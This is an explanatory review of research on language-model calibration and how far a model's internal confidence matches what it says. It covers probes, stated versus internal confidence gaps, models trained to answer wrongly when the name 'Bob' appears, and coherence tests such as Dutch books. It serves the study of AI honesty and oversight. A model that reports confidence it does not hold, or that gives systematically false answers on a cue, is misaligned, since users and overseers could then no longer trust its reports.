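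Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate model, with 83% right, and the paper ranks Claude Opus 4.6, with 76% right, as the best calibrated. But their Brier scores both round to 0.103, and each model's score varied between runs by more than the difference between the two. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 show more clearly that equally accurate models can differ in calibration. Each got about 69% right, but their ECEs were 0.198 and 0.096, respectively. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, got 70.5% right and had an ECE of 0.053, lower than any model's.

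Here, "unknowable" means only that the respondent lacks access to the evidence needed to answer the question. One such question asks for the colour of a kiosk on a particular street corner in Madrid on 1 April 2026. Anyone standing there could have seen it, and the lead author checked the answers against primary sources.

On the unknowable questions, the models mostly gave 25% as their confidence. They were slightly underconfident, since they guessed right more than a quarter of the time, perhaps because some options were more plausible than others. This is good behaviour, but it was made easy by a prompt that defined 25 as a random guess, and a language model obviously can't answer a question about a kiosk in Madrid from memory. Even Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was slightly underconfident on these questions. It was severely overconfident on spatial puzzles and word recall, where a wrong answer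 can look like a right one. A forecast about colds in 2040 is more like the puzzles and recall tasks, because there is plenty of relevant evidence and a plausible argument is easy to construct.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 questions that specialists wrote to be at the edge of expert knowledge. Each has a short answer that its author knows. When the test came out in January 2025, models scored badly but expressed high confidence in their answers. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports calibration errors above 70 points out of 100 for every model tested. These are root-mean-square (RMS) errors, which resemble the ECE but square the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them and then take the square root, so large gaps count for more.

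Later models have lower errors. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* gives these figures as of May 2026:

| Model | Accuracy | RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 |
| Nova Pro | 4.4% | 80 |

On a more recent version of the leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, the most accurate model gets 54.8% right with a calibration error of 39, and the second most accurate gets 46.5% right with a calibration error of 20.

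Much of the improvement could have happened without any change in confidence. A model that always gives 95% confidence has an error of 90 if it gets 5% right and an error of 50 if it gets 45% right. Adding a model's accuracy to its RMS error gives an upper limit on its average confidence. The limit is 84% for Nova Pro and 97% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, so Gemini's lower error may come entirely from answering more questions correctly. The limit is about 67% for the runner-up, so it must have given much lower confidence, and its calibration has clearly improved.

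The way the organisers chose the questions also inflated the early models' calibration errors. They sent a question to human reviewers only if several leading models had failed it, and about 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions passed this filter. A perfectly calibrated model that gives 1,000 answers at 80% confidence would get about 200 wrong. If the organisers kept only the questions it got wrong, the model would score 0% at 80% confidence, an error of 80 points. The filter affects later models less because the organisers didn't use them for filtering, though they may share some weaknesses with the models that were used.

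The answer key to Humanity's Last Exam has errors too. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts re-examine all 2,500 questions. They confirmed 668 without changes, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Models' average accuracy was 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised version, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original problem or answer was wrong. Models' confidence was also strongly associated with errors in the questions or answers.

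A faulty answer key can make a calibrated model look overconfident, as fallible judges did in the earlier example of the long proofs. Experts made the final decisions on the revised key, but it isn't fully independent of the models, because Zhai and colleagues used repeated model answers to flag suspicious questions and suggest repairs. As questions approach the limit of what specialists can judge, a model's mistakes become harder to tell from the specialists' own.

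### Whether longer reasoning helps

Several results suggest that models state better-calibrated confidence when they reason for longer. The LifeEval comparison is one. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini* (Han, 2025) also reported that these two reasoning models had significantly lower calibration errors on Humanity's Last Exam than their predecessors.

Guan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence*, studied problems with many solutions, such as listing every timetable that avoids clashes between courses, teachers and rooms. They compared a model's confidence in its list with recall, the share of all valid solutions that the list contains. They made the problems harder by increasing the number of solutions. Models that reasoned briefly stayed confident as their recall fell, and their expected calibration error (ECE) was above 78 points in every model family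 on the timetable problems. Models that reasoned at length became less confident as the number of solutions grew. Their ECE was at least 18 points lower, and it fell below 10 points for OpenAI's model but stayed above 56 for the open models.

Most of these comparisons are between models that differ in more than how long they reason. Guan and colleagues isolated the effect of reasoning length better by stopping a model after a set number of reflection steps and making it answer immediately. Recall rose and confidence fell as the model reflected more.

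More reasoning doesn't always help. In ConfidenceBench, GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at standard effort, but didn't improve further at high effort (0.121). ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark by Kirichenko and colleagues, in which training models to reason could make them worse at declining to answer unanswerable questions.

The most likely explanation is that reasoning makes confidence more accurate when it exposes mistakes. Someone who declares a list of timetables complete at twelve and then finds a twentieth learns that the first claim was too confident. But if a question leaves out a fact that the answer depends on, further reasoning may just build on an assumption about that fact. Neither paper tests this explanation, and the studies also measure different things, since declining to answer isn't the same as stating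 a low probability.

A forecast for 2040 includes some steps that more reasoning could check and others that it could not. For example, more reasoning could show that the US doesn't routinely count colds, but not that an assumption about vaccines in the 2030s is false.

### Beyond the questions with known answers

Somebody knew the answer to nearly every question in these experiments. Extending the trend to questions that nobody can answer requires estimating how hard they are for the model. Human opinion is a poor guide to this, because the same questions can be easy for one model and hard for another. On the law-school logic puzzles that Michael and colleagues used, o3 got 97% right with an average confidence of 82%, while Llama 3.1 70B got 38% right but was more confident, averaging 90%.

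Defining difficulty by how often the model is wrong requires knowing the answers. Anyone can read LifeEval's window or the number of possible timetables off the question, so these measures of difficulty don't require answers. No similar measure exists for comparing the difficulty of a forecast about colds with that of one about a treaty.

Even with a good measure of difficulty, the size of the error may not carry over. A straight line through the two LifeEval averages gives

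stated confidence = 28.8 + 0.56 × actual chance (both in %).

Reading the line backwards turns a stated 50% into about 38%, which might be a fair correction for those models on that test. But the 7% forecast about colds amounts to 93% confidence that infections will not halve, and the same correction turns that into 114%, which is impossible.

The direction of a model's calibration error is easier to predict safely than its size. If a model's overconfidence grows at every level of difficulty that people can check, it will probably be overconfident at the next level of the same kind of question. Researchers can test this by fitting the trend on questions that any graduate in the subject can mark, and writing down what it implies for questions that only a few specialists can mark. Suppose the trend implies that 60 of 100 claims made with 80% confidence will be true. If the specialists find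 that 58 are true, the prediction has held at the harder level. If they find 80, the overconfidence has disappeared and the prediction was wrong. If they find 30, the overconfidence has grown more than predicted, and the model's confidence has stopped responding to difficulty somewhere between the two levels.

Even if these experiments repeatedly succeeded, the hardest checkable questions would still differ from uncheckable ones because developers can train a model's confidence only on questions with known answers. Developers could simulate this difference by leaving every question above a chosen difficulty out of training and then testing the model on those questions. If calibration error jumped at exactly that level, the smooth trend below it would have come from the training, and there would be no reason to expect it to continue on questions without known answers.

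## Comparing a model's internal confidence with what it says

Suppose a model says it is 95% sure that a proof is sound, while a probe on its activations gives 40%. At least one of these numbers must be off, even if nobody can check the proof, because the share of true claims among all those that get this pair of numbers can't be both 95% and 40%. If the share is 60%, the stated number is 35 points too high and the probe's is 20 points too low. Whatever the share is, the two errors add up to at least 55 points.

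Comparing a model's internal confidence with its stated confidence doesn't require known answers, so researchers could do it even for a forecast about colds in 2040. But a gap between the two numbers doesn't show which one is wrong, and both may be wrong even when they match. The value of the comparison depends on how accurate the internal number is, which researchers have so far measured on questions with known answers.

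### How researchers get an internal number

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the chance that the model would write exactly that answer. Long answers score lower because they have more tokens, so some researchers use a per-token average instead. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, the product is 0.36 and the geometric average is 0.6. The model also splits its probability among different wordings of the same answer, such as "NYC" and "New York City". Researchers can avoid both problems by asking the model whether a proposed answer is true and measuring the probability it assigns to the word "True", which they call P(True).

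Researchers measuring agreement among samples often use a second model to group answers that have the same meaning but different wording. If seven out of ten answers mean the same thing, agreement is 70%.

To build a probe, researchers collect answers that somebody has already marked right or wrong and record the model's activations on each. They then fit weights so that the weighted sum of the activations predicts the mark. For a new answer, the probe converts this sum into a probability that the answer is right.

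In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) give an example where these measures conflict. They asked Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, which company makes the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus from Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58.

| Answer | Chance of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (also counted as right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
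| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |

The model would write "BMW" about three-quarters of the time. P(True) is above 90% for all four answers, although the bus can't come from both Volvo and BMW. Only the probe ranks both right answers above the wrong ones. But it gives 47% to one right answer and 8% to the other, which means nearly the same thing, so its ranking is more useful here than its percentages.

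P(True) helps more on some questions than on others. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) compared it with per-token answer probability on small open models. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on hard science questions, using P(True) instead raised the AUROC from 0.56, barely better than guessing, to 0.89. On questions about popular misconceptions, it raised the AUROC only from 0.59 to 0.67. For the smallest model, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.36 on the misconception questions, which means it tended to be higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Having a model check its own answer may catch a slip in reasoning, but a model that has learned a misconception is likely to judge it true again.

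Agreement between samples has the same weakness, since a model can repeat the same misconception every time. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 99 trivia questions. For four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight, three further samples all gave the same wrong answer. Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better than agreement did, with an AUROC of 0.96 against 0.77 for DeepSeek and 0.94 against 0.79 for Sonnet. The models made only 17 errors in total, but the result suggests that internal measures are not always better than stated confidence.

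### Knowledge that doesn't reach the answer

Work on this comparison goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), in which Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues introduced P(True). They also trained Anthropic's models to predict, before proposing any answer, whether they would get a question right. For each trivia question, they drew 30 answers and trained the model to predict the share that were right. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the largest model predicted an 18% chance that it would answer correctly. This rose to 78% when the prompt included the relevant Wikipedia article.

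These predictions were well calibrated on trivia but often poorly calibrated elsewhere. On a task of supplying the last word of a passage, the model consistently gave itself a low chance of success and got a Brier score of 0.43, much worse than always predicting 50%. Adding that task and two others to the training improved the score to 0.11. The model could predict its own success, but it needed training on marked answers to the same kind of question.

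Later researchers asked whether activations contain more information about the right answer than the output does. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), Hadas Orgad and colleagues found that much of the information about whether an answer is right is in the activations at the answer's tokens. A probe could sometimes pick the right answer from 30 sampled answers even when the model usually gave a wrong one. But probes trained on one dataset worked poorly on others.

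Gekhman and colleagues measured the difference on about 1,700 factual questions, such as who someone's spouse is or which label released a record. They drew 1,000 answers per question from each of three small models and added the correct answer if it was missing. They paired every right answer with every wrong one and counted how often each measure ranked the right one higher. In the Volvo example, the probe ranks the right answer higher in all eight pairs (the full list has two more wrong answers), P(True) does so in five, and the chance of writing the answer does so in three.

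Across the three models, the probe scored an average of 40% higher, in relative terms, than the best measure based on token probabilities. The advantage was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. On 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples brought a smaller practical gain, raising accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. The probe also required training on about 2,000 questions of the same four types.

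### A probe on forecasts

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's internal and stated confidence on questions about news events whose outcomes had since become known. The researchers work for Eternis, which makes the forecasting model they tested, and Goodfire, which specialises in interpreting activations. The model was right 70% of the time when it stated 93% confidence, and 44% of the time when it stated 75%. A probe of the model's activations, trained on outcomes, had an expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for stated confidence.

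However, the probe was no better than stated confidence at separating forecasts that came true from those that didn't, with an AUROC of 0.756 against 0.758. The probe had learned from resolved outcomes how often such forecasts succeed, and anyone with the same outcomes could correct the stated numbers by reading 93% as 70% and 75% as 44%. In a test on maths problems, using a model that had already had calibration training, this kind of correction gave stated confidence a slightly lower ECE than the probe, 0.125 against 0.143.

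Results from two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, are better evidence of hidden information. The probes also separated good forecasts from bad ones better than the stated numbers did, with AUROCs of 0.77 against 0.67 for GLM-4.7-Flash and 0.78 against 0.69 for GLM-4.5-Air. After the researchers removed cases where the written reasoning revealed the answer or a probability, the advantage remained statistically clear only for GLM-4.5-Air.

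The forecasting model's probe was also less well calibrated on unfamiliar questions. Its ECE more than tripled to 0.140 on questions drawn from Al Jazeera's reporting, though the model's stated confidence was still worse, at 0.178. The error could grow much more on forecasts for 2040, since this increase came from only a change of news source.

Sarfati and colleagues also used the probe in a test that doesn't require knowing how the question resolved. They removed one news article at a time from the prompt, which moved the forecast by more than 5 points in 460 cases. In 107 of those cases, the written reasoning changed no more than it would by chance, but the probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the forecast in 79% of the 107. So a user who read only the reasoning could miss an influence that is detectable in the activations.

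### Hedging words and the direction that controls them

Most users see words such as "probably" instead of percentages. In 2024, Gal Yona and colleagues compared these hedges with how consistently a model answered when asked the same question repeatedly. A model that gives the same answer only four times out of ten, for example, should sound doubtful when it gives that answer. The Gemini and GPT models they tested mostly sounded decisive, and their hedges bore little relation to how consistent their answers were. *MetaFaith* (2025) reported the same problem across a wider range of models, and found that prompts based on how people reflect on their own thinking improved the match between a model's wording and its uncertainty by up to 61%. It also found that some methods for matching a model's stated confidence to its accuracy made that confidence a worse reflection of the model's own uncertainty.

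Numerical confidence ratings don't track internal confidence closely either. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, had 30 open models answer questions from eight tasks and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. They compared each rating with the token probability of the chosen option. Averaged over questions, the two measures had a correlation of 0.48 across models, tasks and prompts. From one question to the next, the average correlation was only 0.135. A model with high average token probabilities also tends to give high ratings, but its rating on a particular question is a poor guide to the token probability of that answer. This is partly because both measures are often near their maximum, which leaves little variation to correlate.

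Ziwei Ji and colleagues looked for the cause of the mismatch in the model's activations. They reported in 2025 that a single direction, a pattern of change across the activations that researchers can strengthen or weaken, governs how uncertain a model's wording sounds. The strength of this pattern was only moderately related to how much the model's sampled answers differed in meaning. When they adjusted it so that the wording reflected those differences more closely, confident false answers fell by about 30%.

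In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) trained two probes on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One predicted how often a model would get a question right over 50 attempts, and the other predicted the confidence it would state. The two sets of weights were nearly perpendicular, so they found separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence. Strengthening the confidence direction in a Mistral model raised its average stated confidence on maths problems from 65% to 99%, and weakening it lowered the average to 23%. The problems were the same each time, so stated confidence can change a great deal without any change in difficulty.

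The perpendicular weights are weaker evidence than they may seem. With thousands of activations, two random directions are also nearly perpendicular. Two probes with perpendicular weights can also give similar readings if the activations they use rise and fall together. The steering experiment doesn't have this problem.

Miao and Ungar conclude that the model already contains the information needed for honest confidence, but that this information fails to reach the output. Other results support this only in part. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites probes with AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where small models' stated confidence was close to useless. But *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that the activations of Gemma 3 27B just before it answered separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59.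 The same activations predicted the model's confidence much better, so it had a fairly clear internal confidence that carried little information about whether it was right.

A model's stated confidence can differ from its token probabilities without being a misreport. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that a model computes a confidence estimate, stores it, and retrieves it when it has to state a number, and that this number reflects more than token probabilities. If stated confidence uses information that token probabilities lack, it may be the better estimate.

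### Models trained to answer wrongly on cue

When an ordinary model gives a wrong answer, it is hard to know whether the model represented the right one internally. Alex Mallen and colleagues avoided this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* by training models to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name Bob did. They could then train a probe on easy questions with Alice and test it on hard questions with Bob. A probe that had only learned to predict the model's output would fail this test.

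The best probes in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models" recovered 89% of the difference in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts overall, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train the probes. In an invented example, if a model's answers had an AUROC of 0.95 in truthful contexts and 0.15 in untruthful ones, recovering 75% of the difference would give the probe an AUROC of 0.75 in the untruthful contexts.

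This experiment comes closest of those here to the situation where people can check only easy answers and want to know about hard ones. But the researchers knew the answers to the hard questions too. They had also added the untruthful habit to models that could already answer the questions, so the original knowledge was probably still there for a probe to find. A model that had learned from the start to report what its evaluators believe might have no separate estimate of the truth.

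### Searching for truth without labels

Collin Burns and colleagues proposed in 2022 to train a probe with no marked answers at all. They turned each question into two statements, one answering yes and the other no, and looked for a direction along which the two behave like a claim and its negation. If the probe gives the yes version probability a and the no version probability b, training minimises

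(a + b − 1)² + (the smaller of a and b)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities sum to 100%. The second prevents the probe from assigning 50% to everything. Across six models and ten datasets, this method was 4 percentage points more accurate on average than asking the models directly.

Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that many properties besides truth satisfy this formula. If half the questions end with the word "banana", a probe could give a = 1 and b = 0 for those questions and a = 0 and b = 1 for the rest. Its penalty would be zero, even though its outputs would depend only on the last word of each question. When the researchers added random words to real prompts, the method often found the added word instead of the truth. When they added the opinion of a character called Alice, it often found her opinion.

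In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues search for a set of labels instead of a direction. In the version of their method for large datasets, a model first labels every example, and an automatic step removes contradictions. The researchers then split the examples into groups and, for each group in turn, train the model on the other groups and have it relabel that one. They repeat this process several times. The final labels are ones that the model can predict from one another.

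On tasks such as checking maths solutions, the method did about as well as training on correct labels. It also beat training on human labels at guessing an author's gender from a text, a task that models do much better than people. But it finds only concepts that the model already treats as important. For example, it couldn't discover the researchers' secret preference for poems that mention the sun.

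Callum Canavan and colleagues argued in 2026 that the usual tests are too easy for such methods. In most test datasets, truth is the most noticeable property, true and false examples are about equally common, and the model can give every question a definite answer. No method they tried, including those that learn from easy labelled questions, was reliable on datasets that lacked one of these features, and a set of forecasts for 2040 could lack all three.

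Training for consistency can also increase sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should train models so that related answers fit together, but it acknowledges an experiment in which such training had this effect. Labels that always follow the user's opinion can be easy to predict and free of contradictions.

### Whether a model knows its own errors best

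Kadavath and colleagues tested whether a model has information about its own mistakes that nobody else has. They asked two models of the same size but different training data how likely they were to know the answers to trivia questions, then compared the estimates on questions that only one model got right. Model A averaged 46% on the questions that only it got right and 41% on those that only Model B got right. Model B averaged 48% on its own questions and 41% on A's. If the models had judged only how hard a question is in general, both would have given higher estimates for the same group. Instead, each was about 6 points more confident on the questions that only it got right, so each had some knowledge of its own abilities.

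Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, found that larger models had little or no advantage in predicting their own correctness. They trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict whether their own and each other's answers to exam questions would be correct. When the models could see the answers, Qwen was better than Llama at judging both sets, probably because it knew more of the right answers. When they saw only the questions, Llama predicted its own correctness with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%.

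The last comparison may not be very informative. Llama gets about 78% of these exam questions right, so always predicting "right" would do about as well as either model. Both models may have learned little from the questions alone.

For their other main result, which is stronger, Xiao and colleagues trained one small model on graded answers from eight different models. It predicted each model's errors better than a predictor trained on that model's answers alone. It also worked on Qwen3-32B, whose answers it had never seen. Its ECE there was 0.029, compared with 0.073 for Qwen3-32B's own token probabilities. It transferred less well to a new dataset, where it needed some graded answers to recalibrate.

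These findings are compatible with those of Gekhman and colleagues, because a probe can outperform a model's own output without outperforming an outside model trained on many marked answers. But on questions nobody can check, there are no marked answers to train the outside model on.

### What a probe learns from its labels

Training a probe requires someone to mark answers as right or wrong, so the probe seems to inherit the problem it was meant to solve. If people can mark only easy answers, the probe could learn to detect what a reviewer would believe instead of what is true, as a human simulator would. One reply is that a probe is just a weighted sum, which is too simple to simulate a reviewer by itself. It can detect a reviewer's opinion only if the model already represents that opinion, so it has fewer ways to go wrong than a reporter that is itself a large model. Token probabilities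 and agreement can be measured without labels, but testing whether they are reliable requires labels.

A language model probably represents what people believe, and Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't separate the truth from what humans say. Researchers can use popular misconceptions to test which of the two a probe measures. If the probe gives a high probability to a myth that the model has enough information to reject, it is probably measuring how widely people believe a claim. This test uses only cases where people now know the truth, so it can't rule out that the probe tracks expert opinion on questions where the experts are still wrong. Training on resolved forecasts, as Sarfati and colleagues did, is better in this respect because the labels come from actual events.

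Internal confidence can also be miscalibrated, as the Al Jazeera questions and the unanimous trivia errors show, but comparing it with stated confidence can still be useful. Suppose a probe gives 60% to one group of forecasts and 30% to another, while the model's stated confidence is 90% for both. If the right figures are 50% and 20%, both of the probe's figures are too high, but they still reflect a difference between the groups that is missing from the stated confidence. Someone could use the probe's ranking to choose which forecasts to investigate. Converting that ranking into probabilities would require data on outcomes.

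### Interpreting a gap

The evidence that a model's stated confidence misreports its internal confidence is strongest when several internal measures agree and the probe has done better than stated confidence on similar questions. If a probe gives 40%, samples agree 45% of the time, and the model states 95%, something other than the model's own uncertainty has probably raised the stated number. One possible cause is preference training that rewards confident answers. The gap is a reason to trust the 95% less, even if the right probability is unknown.

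A small gap between stated and internal confidence means less if developers have trained the model to remove it. Training can make the stated confidence match the internal confidence, but it can also change the activations so that the probe's output matches what the model states. Developers would have to check with a measure not used in training, and ideally also with questions whose answers are now known.

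Suppose a probe, repeated samples and the model's stated probability all put the chance of colds halving by 2040 at 7%. Their agreement is some evidence that the model isn't stating one probability while representing another. But all three numbers come from the same model and depend on what it learned about vaccines, ventilation and past public health campaigns. If what it learned made a halving look harder than it is, the three numbers could agree on 7% when a better-informed forecaster would say 20%.

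## Coherence tests that need no answers

Suppose a forecasting system gives a 7% chance that colds will halve by 2040 and, in a separate conversation, an 83% chance that they won't. If the question is precise enough, one or the other must happen, so the two numbers should add up to 100%. They add up to 90%, so we can tell that at least one is wrong without waiting until 2040.

Researchers test a model's coherence by asking it logically related questions and looking for contradictions, such as low probabilities for both a claim and its negation. They have to know how the questions are related, but not the answers. The questions must have answers, though, because on Field's account both probabilities can correctly be low when there is no fact of the matter.

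### Dutch books and de Finetti's theorem

Suppose a forecaster gives the Democrats and the Republicans each a 60% chance of winning an election. A ticket that pays $1 if the Democrats win should then be worth 60 cents to the forecaster, and so should the same ticket on the Republicans. A bettor sells the forecaster both tickets for $1.20. At most one party can win, so the bettor pays out at most $1 and keeps at least 20 cents. A set of bets that guarantees one side a loss, as this one does for the forecaster, is called a Dutch book.

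If the forecaster had said 40% for each party, the answers would be coherent as long as a third candidate could win. But if only two candidates were running, the bettor could buy both tickets for 80 cents and be sure of collecting $1. Whether the numbers are coherent therefore depends on how the events are related, and a tester who gets that wrong may find contradictions that aren't there.

The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a Dutch book, a set of bets that wins in every case, exists exactly when the stated probabilities fit no probability distribution. If the probabilities all come from one distribution, every ticket costs what it pays on average, so no set of bets can win in every case. The other half of the theorem is more useful for testing because it guarantees that a Dutch book exists whenever the probabilities fit no distribution. Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed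 Rationality* that a search for Dutch books therefore covers everything the laws of probability require of a given set of answers. If the search finds no Dutch book, no other coherence test of the same answers will find a violation.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measure incoherence by the largest profit a bettor can guarantee per dollar staked. They list every way the events could turn out. Let pᵢ be the probability the model states for event i, and let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. The bettor chooses a stake bᵢ on each event, where a negative stake means selling tickets instead of buying them. The guaranteed profit is

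max over b of [ min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], subject to Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

The term Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ is what a ticket pays minus what it costs, so the sum is the bettor's total profit in outcome j. The bettor picks the stakes that maximize profit in the worst outcome. Without the limit on total stakes, the bettor could make the profit from any Dutch book arbitrarily large by betting more. Finding these stakes is a linear program, which computers solve quickly unless the list of outcomes is very long.

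In the election example, the best strategy is to sell half a ticket on each party, which guarantees a profit of 10 cents. The forecaster is also 10 points from coherence, since it could fix its answers by lowering each of them 10 points, to 50%. The guaranteed profit in cents always equals this distance in points, where the distance is the smallest limit on how far each answer can move that still allows the whole set to become coherent.

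Real contradictions are often less obvious. In an example from Andrews and Sarkar, a model gave 40.00% to a small fall in a stock, 38.33% to a small rise, and 81.67% to either one happening. The first two add up to only 78.33%. A bettor who buys a third of a ticket on each of them and sells a third of a ticket on the combination makes about 1.1 cents whatever the stock does.

### Contradictions in chess, forecasts and legal judgments

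In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed coherence tests for systems whose decisions people are not good enough to judge. They tried the tests on chess engines, one of the few kinds of superhuman system available at the time. An amateur can't tell whether an engine has evaluated a position correctly, but can see that rotating a board without pawns doesn't change who is winning.

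"Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks" tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that scores positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns doesn't change who is winning, so the score should stay the same. On 200,000 randomly generated positions of this kind, it changed by more than 0.05 in 20% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. Playing the engine's recommended move shouldn't change the score much either, but in 400,000 positions, mostly unremarkable ones from a database of games, it changed by more than 0.5 in 0.03% of cases. In one position from a master-level game, Leela's estimate of Black's chance of winning fell from 68% to 0% after Black played the rook move it recommended.

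Such failures are rare, but random sampling understates how many exist. An automated search that modified positions to make the contradictions larger found up to nine times as many serious contradictions.

The forecasting tests covered 380 questions and used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now obsolete. The table gives the share of tests with a serious violation, meaning a score above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

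| Requirement | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| A claim and its negation sum to 100% | 53% | 11% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the forecast | 31% | 13% |
| Forecasts that can only rise (or fall) over time do so | 42% | 16% |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 69% | 59% |

The last row looks much worse for GPT-4 partly because of how Fluri and colleagues scored it. Bayes' rule requires P(A given B) × P(B) to equal P(B given A) × P(A), and they used the square root of the difference as the score. A difference of 0.04 therefore counts as serious, whereas the probabilities of a claim and its negation have to add up to 20 points more or less than 100% to count as serious.

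In the legal tests, a small language model predicted whether 500 cases involved a human rights violation. Rewording a randomly chosen fact rarely changed its decision, but rewording the fact it weighted most heavily reversed half of its "no violation" decisions. GPT-3.5 also made bail decisions for 1,560 suspects. For 78 of them, it denied bail at first but approved it when given a worse criminal record for the same suspect.

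A contradiction doesn't always mean the system made a mistake. In the earlier bank-run example, forecasts of 10% and 90% were both honest, so two copies of a system could give these two answers and look incoherent. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't account for forecasts that influence the outcomes they predict.

### Whether coherent forecasters are more accurate

If coherence tests are to replace checks against outcomes, coherent forecasters should also turn out to be accurate. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested this with ten kinds of check and questions whose outcomes were known. They measured the bettor's profit in an automated market with logarithmic prices. If the forecaster gives p to a claim and r to its negation, the violation is

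−2 ln( √(p(1 − r)) + √((1 − p)r) ),

which is zero when p + r = 1. Answers of 50% and 60% score 0.010, which Paleka and colleagues set as the threshold for failing. Answers of 60% and 60% score 0.041. Answers of 89% and 1% score 0.057, even though they miss 100% by only 10 points, as 50% and 60% do. The formula treats errors near 0% and 100% as more serious, which is reasonable because a forecaster who says 1% instead of 11% is off by a factor of eleven.

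They compared these violations with Brier scores (lower is better for both) on 242 questions from forecasting websites and 1,000 questions generated from news articles. The forecasters were versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's o1, with and without written reasoning. A correlation near 1 means less coherent forecasters were also less accurate.

| Check | Website questions | News questions |
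|---|---|---|
| Conditional probabilities | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Rewording | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| "A or B" | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional probability check correlated well with Brier scores on both question sets, but negation, the simplest check, correlated in the wrong direction on the news questions. More capable models tend to be both more coherent and more accurate, which accounts for some of the correlation. Error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, correlated with the same Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the combined checks.

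The sample is also small. The comparison on news questions includes only 12 forecasters, and several are the same model prompted in two ways. Even if all 12 were independent, an observed correlation of 0.49 would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.8.

Paleka and colleagues also released 3,000 checks built from 900 questions that resolve by 2028. Researchers can score a system's coherence on the checks now and its accuracy on the questions in 2028. The results will show whether coherence also correlates with accuracy for forecasts made years ahead. So far, nearly all the evidence comes from questions that resolved within months.

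Andrews and Sarkar found a stronger correlation on a narrower task. They chose 100 stock-date pairs between August and December 2025, showed models the stock's previous 60 daily returns, and asked about the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges and asked about all 14 events those ranges can form, each in a separate conversation. The study used 365,100 responses, but about 95% came from one model, GPT-OSS-120B, which they also tested under many other conditions.

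Across 15 models, the average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216. The two measures ranked the models in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Coherence distinguished the models more clearly, with 101 of the 105 pairs differing reliably in profit and only 32 in Brier score.

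Some of the models may have seen the actual returns in training. Memorising an outcome would make a model both more accurate and more coherent, since it would give 100% to what happened and 0% to everything else, so memorisation could strengthen the correlation. It can't explain the coherence of GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model, which was released before the first of the dates.

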